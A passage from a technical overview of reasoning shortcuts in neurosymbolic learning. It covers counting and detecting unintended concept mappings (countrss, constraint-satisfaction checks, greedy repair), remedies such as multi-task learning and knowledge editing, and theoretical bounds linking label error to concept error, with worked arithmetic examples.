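Bortolotti and colleagues show that DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss satisfy the condition. Both compute a weighted average of the label distributions for each concept vector, and an average of two certain but different predictions is never certain. Deep Symbolic Learning also satisfies the condition. It selects its most probable concept vector and looks up the label in a table.

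Concept bottleneck models whose final layer is linear do not satisfy this condition in general. Such a layer gives each label a score and turns the scores into probabilities. When the network splits its probability between two concept vectors, the layer averages their scores, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose one concept vector gives three labels the scores 10, 0 and 9, and another gives them 0, 10 and 9. If the network puts all its probability on either vector, that vector's top label gets a probability of about 0.73. If it splits its probability equally between them, the scores become 5, 5 and 9, and the third label gets about 0.96. The network can therefore predict the third label by mixing two concept vectors that stand for the first and second labels.

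Logic Tensor Networks do not always satisfy extremality when their fuzzy versions of "and" and "or" come from the standard families of t-norms and t-conorms, although the 2026 overview states that they do. For example, the Łukasiewicz "or" is a t-conorm that adds the two degrees of truth and caps the result at 1. If a system hedges equally between "neither" and "both", each concept has a degree of 0.5, and this "or" gives "stop" a degree of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Hedging therefore carries no penalty, even though the "neither" vector leads to "go".

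With such a system, the concepts can be wrong even when the count is zero. Suppose a car has a front and a rear camera and uses the same pedestrian detector for both. It must stop if either image shows a pedestrian, and in the training data, either both images show one or neither does. The only deterministic detector that fits these data is the correct one. But under the Łukasiewicz "or", a detector that gives every pedestrian a degree of 0.5 also fits perfectly. When a pedestrian later appears in only one image, "stop" gets a degree of only 0.5. DeepProbLog would have penalised this detector during training, because it would have given "stop" a probability of only 0.75.

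### Counting with a computer

No general formula gives the number of maps that fit the labels when the network's structure limits which maps it can learn. Checking the maps one by one soon becomes impossible as the number of concepts grows, because k yes-or-no concepts have (2^k)^(2^k) maps, which is 256 for two concepts, about 17 million for three and about 2 × 10¹⁹ for four.

Bortolotti and colleagues wrote a program called countrss to deal with this and released it as part of rsbench, their collection of test tasks. It represents a map as a matrix of zeros and ones, with one row for each true concept value and one column for each predicted value. This is the matrix for the map that swaps pedestrians and red lights, which Marconato and colleagues use as an illustration:

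| True value | Predicts red light | Predicts no red light | Predicts pedestrian | Predicts no pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No red light | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No pedestrian | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A smaller matrix records which predicted concept depends on which true concept. The program then builds one logical formula with a variable for each entry of the two matrices. The formula requires that the matrices agree with each other, that each true value has exactly one predicted value, and that the rules give the correct label for the predicted concepts of each training combination. The matrix above meets these requirements. A matrix that maps red lights correctly but always predicts no pedestrian does not, because it gives the wrong label when there is a pedestrian and no red light.

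Every solution of the formula is a fitting map, so counting the maps means counting the solutions, a problem called *model counting*. For small tasks, countrss can do this exactly. For larger ones, it uses ApproxMC, which adds random constraints that each remove about half of the solutions. Once few enough remain, ApproxMC counts them and doubles the result once for every constraint it added. For example, if 50 solutions remain after ten constraints, the estimate is 50 · 2¹⁰ = 51,200. Users can choose how close the estimate should be and with what probability. A developer who only wants to know whether any shortcut exists can instead use the exact test in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*.

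Bortolotti and colleagues tried countrss on two rules for three bits. AND gives the label 1 if all three bits are 1, and XOR gives the label 1 if an odd number of them are. Their published totals include the identity:

| Rule | Training data | Fitting maps | Unintended maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | all eight combinations | 6 | 5 |
| XOR | all eight combinations | 24 | 23 |
| AND | one example with label 1 | 48 | 47 |
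| AND | one example with label 0 | 336 | 335 |
| XOR | one example | 192 | 191 |

We can reproduce these totals by hand if each predicted bit depends on exactly one true bit. There are six ways to match three predicted bits with three true ones, and four ways to read each bit (correctly, reversed, always 0 or always 1), so there are 6 · 4³ = 384 candidate maps. With examples of all eight combinations of the true bits, AND allows only correct readings, so six maps remain. XOR allows the network to reverse either no bits or any two, which gives four options for each matching and 24 maps in total. A single XOR example rules out half of the candidates. A single AND example with the label 1 requires all three predicted bits to be 1, which leaves 48 candidates. An AND example with the label 0 rules out the 48 candidates that predict three 1s and leaves 336.

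Bortolotti and colleagues later used an extended version of countrss on a larger task, in which the label says whether the sum of two digits is odd and the network reads the digits separately. This task is also simple enough to check by hand. A shared reader fits if it keeps even digits even and odd digits odd, or if it turns every even digit into an odd one and vice versa. With the eight digits from 0 to 7, each of these options allows 4⁸ = 65,536 readers. The published estimates match this calculation if the left and right digits can also trade places, which doubles the total. This time the numbers exclude the identity:

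| Number of different digits | Unintended maps, by hand | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 11 |
| 4 | 63 | 63 |
| 5 | 359 | 370 ± 15 |
| 6 | 2,915 | 2,980 ± 100 |
| 7 | 24,191 | 25,600 ± 2,600 |
| 8 | 262,143 | 262,000 ± 15,000 |

The approximate counter is therefore accurate on this task, with the exact value inside the published margin in every row.

The assumptions behind the encoding are a bigger limitation than the approximation. Like the counting theorem, countrss requires one true concept vector per input and one label per concept vector. Bortolotti and colleagues say that every task in rsbench except BDD-OIA meets these requirements. The encoding also assumes that the network is *disentangled*, meaning that each predicted concept depends on a single true concept. Marconato and colleagues say that without this assumption, the formula would need orders of magnitude more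 variables than current solvers can handle.

Disentanglement is a reasonable assumption for a network that processes digits one at a time, but not for one that processes a whole street scene. The assumption can change which of two rules seems more ambiguous. With disentanglement, the table for three bits shows that XOR has four times as many fitting maps as AND when the data are complete. If the network can learn any map, AND has 7⁷ = 823,543 fitting maps and XOR has 4⁴ · 4⁴ = 65,536.

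For the driving rule, two maps fit a disentangled network, the identity and the swap, compared with 27 for an unrestricted one. One of the 25 excluded maps reports a red light whenever there is a pedestrian or a red light. It is excluded because its red-light prediction depends on both true concepts. A developer whose network processes the whole dashcam image could therefore get a low count from countrss and still have a car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights.

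## How background knowledge rules out unintended mappings

A car can confuse pedestrians with red lights and still follow the driving rule, because "pedestrian or red light" gives the same answer as "red light or pedestrian". Swapping the two concepts is a *symmetry* of the rule, meaning a change that leaves its answers the same. A rule with fewer symmetries leaves the network fewer ways to get the concepts wrong.

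### Symmetries of a rule

If the data contain all combinations and α only renames them, the condition for fitting the labels, β*(α(g)) = β*(g), means that α is a symmetry of the rule. A collapse satisfies the same equation but is not strictly a symmetry, because no map can undo it.

Of the two rules compared earlier, "C₁ or C₂" leaves the two bits open and 2C₁ + C₂ fixes them. Putting ordinary addition between them shows how the symmetries disappear:

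| True bits | C₁ or C₂ | C₁ + C₂ | 2C₁ + C₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| *Fitting maps, if the network can learn any map* | 27 | 4 | 1 |

Addition gives 1, 1 a unique label, so a network that fits the labels can no longer confuse it with another pair. But swapping the bits still turns 0, 1 into 1, 0 without changing the label. Multiplying one bit by 2 removes this last symmetry because 0, 1 and 1, 0 then have different labels.

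The label 2C₁ + C₂ is the number whose binary digits are C₁ and C₂, so anyone who collects this label has already labelled both concepts, and the rule saves no work. Rules are more useful when the structure of the network already removes some symmetries. If the same classifier processes each bit separately, it cannot exchange their positions and can only rename their values. Ordinary addition is then enough to rule out any renaming, because 0 + 0 = 0 fixes the value 0 and 1 + 1 = 2 fixes the value 1. XOR still allows the classifier to swap 0 and 1, because swapping them in both bits leaves the label unchanged.

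### Training on several tasks at once

In the toy digit task, with 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a single reader also processes every image, and 60 ways of reading the four digits fit both sums. One of them reads every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4, which still gives 9. Because 4 appears only on the left and 5 only on the right, this has the same effect as swapping the two positions.

One remedy is *multi-task learning*, in which developers train the system on several tasks that share the same concepts but have different rules. For the toy digits, the system could also predict the product, or whether the first digit is greater than the second. We can count the readings that fit each pair of images and multiply:

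| Labels | Readings of 4 and 5 | Readings of 3 and 2 | Fitting maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| comparison | 55 | 45 | 2,475 |
| sum | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| sum and comparison | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| product | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| sum and product | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| product and comparison | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Marconato and colleagues discuss two of these combinations in the overview. They point out that adding the comparison to the sum still leaves shortcuts, such as reading 4, 5, 3 and 2 as 3, 6, 4 and 1. They then recommend using the sum and the product together, and mistakenly state that only the intended map fits both. Two numbers with sum 9 and product 20 must be 4 and 5, the solutions of t² − 9t + 20 = 0, but the equation does not determine which image shows which number. A map that swaps 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, or both, still predicts every sum and product correctly.

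Further labels that ignore the order of the digits, such as the larger of the two, would not help either. The comparison helps because it depends on the order. An additional image pair can have the same effect. If the training data also include a 5 next to a 3, with the sum 8 and the product 15, the reader must read the 5 as a digit that is in both {4, 5} and {3, 5}. It must therefore read the 5 correctly, and this determines how it reads the other three digits.

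In a 2023 experiment, Marconato and colleagues used overlapping pairs of this kind: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. Two readings fit the sums alone, the correct one and one that turns 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 1, 0, 1 and 4. The products alone fix 0 but allow 1 and 3 to be swapped, and they leave 2 unconstrained because it occurs only next to a 0. If the 2 can take any of ten values, 20 readings fit the products (the paper counts eight because it allows the 2 only four values). Only the correct reading fits both the sums and the products.

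The trained systems largely behaved as expected from these counts. With the Semantic Loss, a system trained on sums alone scored 99.5 out of 100 on the labels and 0.0 on the concepts, as expected from the unintended reading, which gets all four digits wrong. (These are F₁ scores, which combine the share of predictions that are correct with the share of true cases found.) When trained on products alone, the system scored 76.1 on the concepts and never recognised a 2. When trained on both tasks, it scored 99.8 on the concepts. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks scored 99.8 and 98.3 on the concepts when trained on both tasks.

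### Why another task acts like another rule

The same 2023 paper proves that training on several tasks is equivalent to training on one task whose rule joins all the rules with "and". The training objective adds up the log-probabilities of the correct labels for all T tasks. When each concept vector has one label per task, none of these terms can exceed zero, so the total reaches its maximum of zero only if every term is zero. A map is therefore optimal exactly when it fits every task:

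β₁(α(g)) = β₁(g), …, β_T(α(g)) = β_T(g) for every g in the support

A renaming of the concepts remains possible only if it is a symmetry of every rule. When choosing a second task, developers can therefore look for one that treats the confusable concepts differently.

In the driving example, suppose each training image has one label for an ordinary car and another for an ambulance in an emergency, which must stop for pedestrians but not for red lights. A lone red light then has the labels "stop" and "go", while any image with a pedestrian has "stop" and "stop". If the network can learn any map, the number of fitting maps falls from 27 to 1 · 1 · 2² = 4. The system can no longer confuse a lone pedestrian with a lone red light. It can still be wrong about whether there is a red light when there is also a pedestrian, because both vehicles must stop for the pedestrian either way. Using the ambulance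 rule during training would therefore prevent most of the damage that badly learned concepts can cause when the rule is added only afterwards.

But multi-task learning requires collecting a second set of labels, and drivers' braking logs do not record what an ambulance would have done. It may also be hard to find a naturally occurring second task that removes every shortcut. According to the overview's survey of remedies, researchers have tested multi-task learning against shortcuts only on arithmetic with digit images, not on driving or visual logic.

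### Editing the rules

Developers can also add a constraint that holds for every input, so it needs no new labels. Researchers call this *knowledge editing*. For the driving task, Marconato and colleagues suggest adding the rule that a red light and a green light are never on together. If the network then outputs a red light in place of a pedestrian crossing at a green light, it has to output red and green together, which the constraint forbids.

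This works only if the network predicts the green light correctly, which the driving rule does not require. The network could output a red light and no green light for this image, and keep the wrong concepts. To count how much the constraint helps, suppose the data contain all six combinations of pedestrian, red light and green light in which the two lights are not both on. Two of these combinations lead to "go" and four to "stop". Without the constraint, a network that can learn any map has two possible outputs for each "go" combination and six for each "stop" combination, so 2² · 6⁴ = 5,184 maps fit the labels. The constraint removes two of the six outputs for "stop", which leaves 2² · 4⁴ = 1,024 maps.

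The effect is much larger for a disentangled network that already recognises green lights. Its only shortcut before the edit is to swap pedestrians and red lights, which the new constraint rules out. An edit that has little effect on its own can therefore remove all remaining shortcuts when the network has the right structure.

Adding a true constraint can only rule out unintended mappings, because the intended one still satisfies it. But such constraints are hard to find. In their 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues warn that experts may not be available to supply them, and that it may be impossible to tighten the rules without also excluding the intended concepts.

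Digit addition shows this limit. To stop a reader from swapping 4 and 5, a developer would need a rule that treats the left and right digits differently. "The left digit is smaller" would work for 4 + 5, but it is false for 3 + 2. Changing the sum to, say, twice the left digit plus the right one would also break the symmetry, but that is a different task, and the training data is labeled with ordinary sums. The rule of addition is already correct and complete, so there is nothing to edit. The comparison label rules out the swap by adding a new fact about each pair of images.

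The overview lists knowledge editing as untested on all four groups of tasks it surveys: arithmetic, two kinds of visual logic puzzle, and driving.

### Shortcuts as a constraint satisfaction problem

For larger tasks, developers need a systematic way to find the remaining maps. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino translate the question into a *constraint satisfaction problem*. Such a problem consists of variables, the values they can take, and constraints on those values, like a sudoku. (He and Li use a related translation to study learnability.)

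For each digit, the value that the digit-reading network assigns to its images is a variable, written r(4) for images of a 4. The training example 4 + 5 = 9 then becomes the constraint r(4) + r(5) = 9. Every solution to the full set of constraints is a mapping that fits the labels. If the rules and labels are correct, the intended mapping, in which r(4) = 4 and so on, is a solution, so the task has no shortcuts when there is no other solution.

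The main example in the paper has the digits 0 to 3 and two constraints:

r(0) + r(3) = 3 and r(1) + r(2) = 3

Takemura et al. mostly consider *one-to-one* maps, in which the reader uses each value exactly once. The reader can then give a 0 any of the four values, which fixes its value for a 3. The two remaining values also add up to 3, and the reader can assign them to 1 and 2 in either order. That makes 4 · 2 = 8 fitting maps, seven of them unintended.

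Adding r(1) = 1 reduces the eight maps to two, not the four given in the paper's introduction. If r(1) is 1, then r(2) must be 2, which leaves two ways to assign 0 and 3 to the remaining digits. A worked example in the paper's appendix also arrives at two. Without the one-to-one restriction, four maps would fit, because r(0) could take any of the four values.

### The constraint graph

Takemura and colleagues draw a *constraint graph* to see which digits influence each other. It has a point for each digit and a line between any two digits that appear in the same constraint. In the example above, one line joins 0 and 3, another joins 1 and 2, and no line connects the two pairs.

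Separate parts like these usually allow many shortcuts. Without the one-to-one restriction, the total number of solutions is the product of the numbers for each part. In the toy digit task, for example, the pairs {4, 5} and {2, 3} gave 10 · 6 = 60. The restriction lowers the total because the reader cannot reuse a value from one part in the other. In the four-digit example, it reduces the count from 4 · 4 = 16 to 8.

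A connected graph does not guarantee that the concepts are identifiable, however. Suppose that there are three values, 0, 1 and 2, and that the rules require

r(1) = r(0) + 1 and r(2) = r(1) + 1,

where counting starts again at 0 after 2 (arithmetic modulo 3). The graph is a connected chain, but three maps fit. The reader can turn 0, 1, 2 into 0, 1, 2, into 1, 2, 0 or into 2, 0, 1. It is like knowing that each of three people arrived an hour after the last without knowing when the first one came.

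### A necessary test that is not sufficient

Takemura and colleagues call a set of constraints *discriminative* if exchanging two values in a fitting map never produces another fitting map. The driving rule would fail a test of this kind, because exchanging pedestrians and red lights produces a second fitting map.

Every shortcut-free task with a one-to-one intended map passes the test. Only the intended map fits such a task, so exchanging two of its values gives a different map, which cannot fit. If a task with a one-to-one intended map fails the test, it therefore has a shortcut. This makes the test a quick way to find problems.

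But a task can pass this test and still have shortcuts. In the modular example, exchanging 0 and 1 in the correct reading gives 1, 0, 2, which breaks the first constraint because 0 is not 1 + 1. Every other exchange, in any of the three fitting maps, also breaks a constraint, so the task passes. The test misses the task's two shortcuts because it exchanges only two values at a time, while each shortcut moves three values around in a circle.

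Testing all rearrangements of the values, instead of just the exchanges, is still not enough to show that only one map fits. Takemura and his co-authors consider the rearrangements that turn *every* fitting map into a fitting map, and note that several maps may fit even when the only such rearrangement leaves everything in place. This happens if we add the constraint that r(0) is not 2 to the modular example. The readings 0, 1, 2 and 1, 2, 0 still fit, while 2, 0, 1 does not. Moving every value up by one turns the first reading into the second but turns the second into the excluded one, so the rules as a whole no longer have a symmetry, even though a shortcut remains.

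The researchers suspect that a connected graph and strong enough constraints could together guarantee a unique solution, but they do not specify how strong the constraints must be. Until someone finds such a condition, certifying that a task has only one solution requires searching for a second.

### What the one-to-one restriction hides

The restriction to one-to-one maps can make a task look safe when it is not. MNIST-Half, a benchmark task with the digits 0 to 4, has four training sums:

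0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6

The first equation forces r(0) = 0, and the second then forces r(1) = 1. The other two give r(3) = 5 − r(2) and r(4) = 6 − r(2). Since no value may exceed 4, r(2) has to be at least 2, and three maps fit:

| Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | One-to-one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | yes |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | no, 2 and 4 have the same value |
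| 4 | 1 | 2 | no, 1 and 3 have the same value |

Under the restriction, only the intended map remains, and the task counts as shortcut-free. But an ordinary network can learn either of the other two maps, because the sums don't require it to assign different values to different digits. If it learned the map in the middle row, it would answer 5 when it sees a 3 and a 4. If the network has ten possible outputs instead of five, r(2) can be anything from 0 to 5, and six maps fit.

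Takemura and colleagues argue that considering only one-to-one maps loses nothing when checking whether a task has any shortcuts, because a unique solution already excludes the maps that merge values. MNIST-Half shows that this argument fails if the solution is unique only among one-to-one maps, rather than among all maps. The paper reports the number of solutions with and without the restriction, and a developer should rely on the unrestricted count unless something else in the training prevents the model from merging values.

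### Certifying and repairing a task

To search for a second solution, the researchers use *answer set programming*, a language in which a programmer describes the conditions on a solution and a solver finds everything that satisfies them. The check has four steps:

1. Generate all candidate maps, with or without the one-to-one restriction.
2. Turn each constraint into a prohibition. For r(0) + r(3) = 3, the program forbids any map in which the two values add up to something else.
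3. Confirm that the intended map satisfies every constraint. If it does not, the developer has made a mistake in the rules or the encoding.
4. Forbid the intended map as well, and ask the solver for any map that is left.

If the solver finds no map, this proves that no other map of the chosen kind fits. Any map it does find is a specific shortcut that the developer can inspect. On MNIST-Half, the solver returns the two collapses without the restriction, but finds no map once the restriction is added.

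The paper also gives a *greedy repair* procedure for tasks that fail the check. When the solver finds a shortcut, the procedure picks a digit that the shortcut maps to the wrong value and adds a constraint that fixes this digit to its correct value. It repeats this until the check finds no shortcuts. In the four-digit example, the solver might first find the swap of 1 and 2. The procedure adds r(1) = 1, which leaves the swap of 0 and 3, and then adds r(0) = 0, which leaves only the intended map. The modular example needs only one constraint.

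Each round removes at least one shortcut and never removes the intended map, so the number of rounds cannot exceed the number of shortcuts. It also cannot exceed the number of digits, because any surviving shortcut must agree with all the values fixed so far, and each round therefore fixes a new digit.

A constraint such as r(1) = 1 specifies how the network must classify certain images, so it is not background knowledge in the ordinary sense. Training can enforce it only if someone identifies some images of a 1. In practice, the repair procedure therefore produces a list of concepts to label.

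Labelling one concept with four possible values divides the fitting maps into at most four groups, so a developer needs at least two labels to single out one map among eight. In general, if k + 1 maps fit and there are m values, the developer needs at least log_m(k + 1) labels, rounded up. Labelling every digit on which the fitting maps disagree is always enough. In the four-digit example, two labels are enough, because r(0) = 0 leaves two maps and r(1) = 1 decides between them. Labelling 0 and then 3 would waste the second label, since r(0) = 0 already implies r(3) = 3.

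### How hard the problems are to compute

A single alternative map proves that a task has a shortcut, and a computer can check such a map quickly. Proving that a task has no shortcuts requires ruling out every alternative. Takemura and colleagues show that deciding whether a task has no shortcuts is *coNP-complete*, so an algorithm can solve every case quickly only if P = NP.

The proof turns logical formulas into concept-learning tasks. For each variable in the formula, the task has two network outputs and two values, "true" and "false". Assigning the values to the outputs in the intended order represents a true variable, and reversing them represents a false one. The constraints always accept the intended map, but they accept another map only if its choices make the formula true. An extra variable that must be false ensures that the intended map does not itself represent a solution. The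 task is therefore shortcut-free exactly when the formula has no solution, and deciding whether a formula has no solution is a standard coNP-complete problem.

The construction also gives one shortcut for each solution of the formula, so counting shortcuts is as hard as counting solutions. That problem is *#P-complete*, and theorists believe it is harder still.

Finding the smallest repair is also hard. Suppose a developer wants to use as few constraints as possible from a list in which each constraint fixes a certain group of concepts. When there are no other rules, this is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. The greedy procedure avoids this difficulty because it does not guarantee the smallest repair.

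These results describe the worst case. They don't prevent a solver from dealing quickly with the tasks that people actually use.

### Results on eight benchmark tasks

Takemura and colleagues tried their methods on eight tasks from rsbench. They stopped each search at 10,000 maps. The counts exclude the intended map, and the last column gives the number of values that greedy repair had to fix when the reader was free to merge values:

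| Task | Network outputs | Shortcuts, all maps | Shortcuts, one-to-one maps | Values fixed by greedy repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (visual patterns) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR (visual objects) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | failed |
| BDD-OIA (real driving scenes) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
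| SDD-OIA (synthetic driving scenes) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | failed |

Each search took about half a second or less. Restricting the search to one-to-one maps removed every shortcut in MNIST-Half and MNIST-Math, so a developer who used only the restricted check would wrongly consider both tasks safe for an ordinary network.

We can confirm the result for MNIST-EvenOdd by hand. Its training sums never combine an even digit with an odd one, so its constraint graph has two parts. The even digits have the same four sums as in the earlier example: 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8. The value assigned to 6 determines the values of the other even digits, and only values from 1 to 6 keep them all between 0 and 9. The odd digits also allow six readings, which makes 36 maps, of which 35 are shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues gave the total as 7 · 7 = 49 in 2023, but the equations they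 list allow only six readings on each side. Only one shortcut keeps all ten digits distinct. It reads each digit as the one five places away, so 0 and 5 are exchanged, for example. Fixing one even and one odd digit at their correct values removes all 35 shortcuts.

The counts for the other tasks are less informative about real training sets. For the driving and visual tasks, the researchers used between two and eight handmade examples instead of the full data, and they reduced Kandinsky from 18 concepts to eight. More examples add constraints, which can only remove shortcuts. A count of zero would therefore also hold for the full data of the same task, but a count of 10,000 does not show that the full BDD-OIA data allows that many.

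The two failures of greedy repair are puzzling, because the procedure as the researchers describe it fixes a new output in every round. It should finish after at most eight rounds on CLE4EVR and 21 on SDD-OIA, however weak the constraints are, and they allowed 100. They attribute the failure on SDD-OIA to weak constraints and the hardness of finding a minimal repair, but the cause is more likely to be in the implementation or the encoding. Random repair, which they tried for comparison, succeeded in 80% of runs on CLE4EVR, after fixing about seven values on average.

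The successful repairs fixed all eight outputs for Kandinsky and all 21 for BDD-OIA. With so few examples, the rules therefore did not reduce the number of concept labels the developer had to provide.

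## When low label error guarantees low concept error

In the toy digit task, 60 readings of the digits fit the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Marconato and colleagues reduced these to one by adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8. Both additions are necessary, because either one alone would leave six readings. With only 5 + 3 = 8 added, the value assigned to the 5 determines the values of the other three digits, but the 5 can still take any value from 3 to 8.

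These examples help because they enlarge the support (the set of true combinations in the training data). More images of the original two pairs would not rule out any of the 60 readings.

The example 5 + 5 = 10 determines the value of 5 only if the same network reads both images. If one network reads the left digit and another reads the right, they can assign different values to a 5, as long as the values add up to ten. The right-hand network can read a 5 as any value from 2 to 9. Each of these eight choices determines every other value except those in 3 + 2 = 5, which can still be read in six ways. The same four examples therefore leave 8 · 6 = 48 fitting maps instead of one.

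### Giving each output its own object

An extractor is *factorised* if it splits the input into objects and predicts each concept from its own object alone. It is *shared* if it also uses the same network for every object. We can compare these designs by counting fitting maps when the data contain every combination:

| Rule | Any network | One object per output, in any order | Each output reads its own object | One shared reader |
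|---|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian or red light | 27 | 2 | 1 | not applicable |
| XOR of two bits | 16 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| sum of two digits | about 5 × 10⁷⁸ | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the driving task, suppose the pedestrian output depends only on the crossing and the red-light output only on the traffic light. When there is no pedestrian and no red light, the label is "go", so both outputs must be negative. When only a pedestrian is present, the red-light output has the same input as before and stays negative, so the pedestrian output must be positive for the car to stop. The same argument applies when only a red light is present, so the identity is the only mapping that fits the labels. The second column still allows pedestrians and red lights to be swapped because it does not specify which object each output depends on.

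XOR keeps one shortcut even under these conditions, the familiar double flip of both bits.

MNIST tasks have this structure because the experimenters supply each digit as a separate image in a known position. A dashcam image isn't divided this way, so something has to locate the crossing and the traffic light before the right output can process each of them. An object detector can do this, but it has usually learned from boxes that people drew and named, which brings back much of the labelling work that training on "stop" and "go" was supposed to avoid. For a concept such as "pedestrian present", finding the object and predicting the concept are almost the same task.

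Experiments on BDD-OIA, the dataset of real driving scenes, are far from the ideal. *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses frames that a pretrained object detector and a further network have already turned into 2,048 numbers each. A single linear layer then predicts all 21 concepts from those numbers. Each output can use information about the whole scene, so the pedestrian output can respond to traffic lights.

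### Knowledge complexity and shortcut risk

The counts so far apply to systems that fit every label. Trained networks usually make some mistakes, so developers also need to know what a label error of, say, 1% implies about concept error. *Label risk* is the expected error on labels, and *concept risk* is the expected error on concepts.

Yang and colleagues begin with the rules. They define the *knowledge complexity* of a task as the average number of concept vectors that the label rules out:

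KC = E_y [ number of concept vectors c that are inconsistent with y under K ]

If all four combinations of the two concepts in the driving rule are equally common, a quarter of the images have the label "go". That label rules out three of the four concept vectors, and "stop" rules out one, so KC = ¼ · 3 + ¾ · 1 = 1.5. The highest useful value is 3, because the true vector can never be ruled out. The name "complexity" is a little misleading, since a high value makes the concepts easier to learn.

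| Rule, all combinations equally common | Vectors ruled out (KC) | Maximum | Vectors left on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian or red light | 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| XOR of two bits | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2C₁ + C₂ | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| sum of two digits | 93.3 | 99 | 6.7 |

They then define the *shortcut risk* as concept risk minus label risk, measuring both by the negative logarithm of the probability the system assigns to the correct answer. In the earlier driving example, the extractor gave "red light only" a probability of 0.72 and "stop" a total of 0.92. If the image shows only a red light, the concept loss is −log 0.72 = 0.33 and the label loss is −log 0.92 = 0.08, a difference of 0.25. If it shows only a pedestrian, to which the extractor gave 0.02, the concept loss is 3.91 and the difference is 3.83. The difference can't be negative for a probabilistic system, because the label's probability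 includes that of the true concept vector.

The main theorem concerns networks that can represent any mapping from images to concepts. If the knowledge complexity is below its maximum, there is an extractor with a label risk of zero and an infinite concept risk, so the shortcut risk has no upper limit. The reason is short. A complexity below the maximum means that at least one label leaves two or more concept vectors. For images with that label, the extractor can put all its probability on a wrong vector. The label is still right, but the true vector has a probability of zero, and −log 0 is infinite. (The published proof has the network make mistakes on all inputs, which is more than the condition allows: in the driving task, it must get every "go" image right. Mistakes on one group of images are enough.)

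Concept risk can be infinite under this measure even when a network gets almost every image right. A single confident error is enough, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a red light in one image out of 1,000. The theorem proves that low label risk does not limit concept risk, but it does not prove that most of the concepts will be wrong.

Yang and colleagues also derive upper limits for restricted networks. One limit applies if pretraining has already pushed the probability of every wrong concept vector below some ε:

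expected shortcut risk ≤ ½ · ln(number of concept vectors − KC) + γ

Here γ is a constant that shrinks to zero with ε. The other limit has the same form but a larger constant, and applies to networks that smoothing keeps from being very confident. Both limits fall as the rules become more informative. They are loose, though, because for digit addition the first term is ½ · ln 6.7 = 0.95 even for a network with ε = 0, which is always right and has a shortcut risk of zero.

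He and Li point out in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2025) that a low shortcut risk does not imply good concepts either. For example, under the rule 2C₁ + C₂, each label has only one concept vector, so label risk and concept risk are equal and the shortcut risk is zero for every network, even an untrained one.

Knowledge complexity is also limited as a guide because it is an average over labels, so it ignores the network's structure and the way examples constrain each other. XOR has a higher complexity than the driving rule, but when each output depends only on its own object, the driving rule determines the concepts and XOR does not. Adding one example of 0 + 0 = 0 to a set of 30,000 sums barely changes the average, but it rules out every concept mapping that gets 0 wrong.

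Yang and colleagues tested the measure on six versions of digit addition, each with 30,000 training examples. Knowing the label left an average of 7.40 to 8.80 possible digit pairs, depending on the version. Concept accuracy was generally lowest on the version with the most possible pairs, but it did not fall steadily as the number of pairs rose. With DeepProbLog, it was 23% on the version with the fewest pairs, 53% on the third and 3% on the last, and on most versions the results varied by more than 20 percentage points between runs.

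### One extractor applied to several inputs

Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, obtain a guarantee by also assuming that one shared extractor reads all k inputs, such as k digits to be added, and that each input is drawn independently from the same distribution. They measure risk as the share of wrong predictions.

Their condition on the rule considers only identical tuples, in which all k inputs have the same value. A rule is *k-unambiguous* if different identical tuples always have different labels:

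β(c, …, c) ≠ β(c′, …, c′) whenever c ≠ c′

Addition passes the test because k copies of a digit add up to k times that digit, so different digits give different labels. For example, 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 give 0, 2 and 4. XOR of two bits fails because (0, 0) and (1, 1) both have the label 0. XOR of three bits passes because (0, 0, 0) has the label 0 and (1, 1, 1) has the label 1. A shared reader cannot use the earlier three-bit shortcut, which flipped two bits and kept the third.

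The condition is necessary because of cases like one where every training image shows the same digit. The system then sees only one tuple, with that digit in every position. If a tuple filled with another digit would give the same label, the extractor can output that other digit every time, with a label risk of 0 and a concept risk of 1.

The proof that the condition is also sufficient takes a few lines. Let e_ij be the probability that an input has the true value i and the extractor reads it as j. The concept risk R_C is the sum of all e_ij with i ≠ j. Because the inputs are independent, the probability that all k inputs have the value i and the extractor reads every one of them as j is e_ij^k. The rule is k-unambiguous, so the label is wrong whenever this happens. The label risk R_Y is therefore at least the sum of these probabilities:

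R_Y ≥ Σ_{i≠j} e_ij^k ≥ R_C^k / (m(m − 1))^(k−1)

Here m is the number of concept values, so there are m(m − 1) kinds of mistake. The second inequality holds because, for a given total, the sum of k-th powers is smallest when the mistakes are spread evenly over all kinds. Rearranging gives

R_C ≤ (m(m − 1))^((k−1)/k) · R_Y^(1/k)

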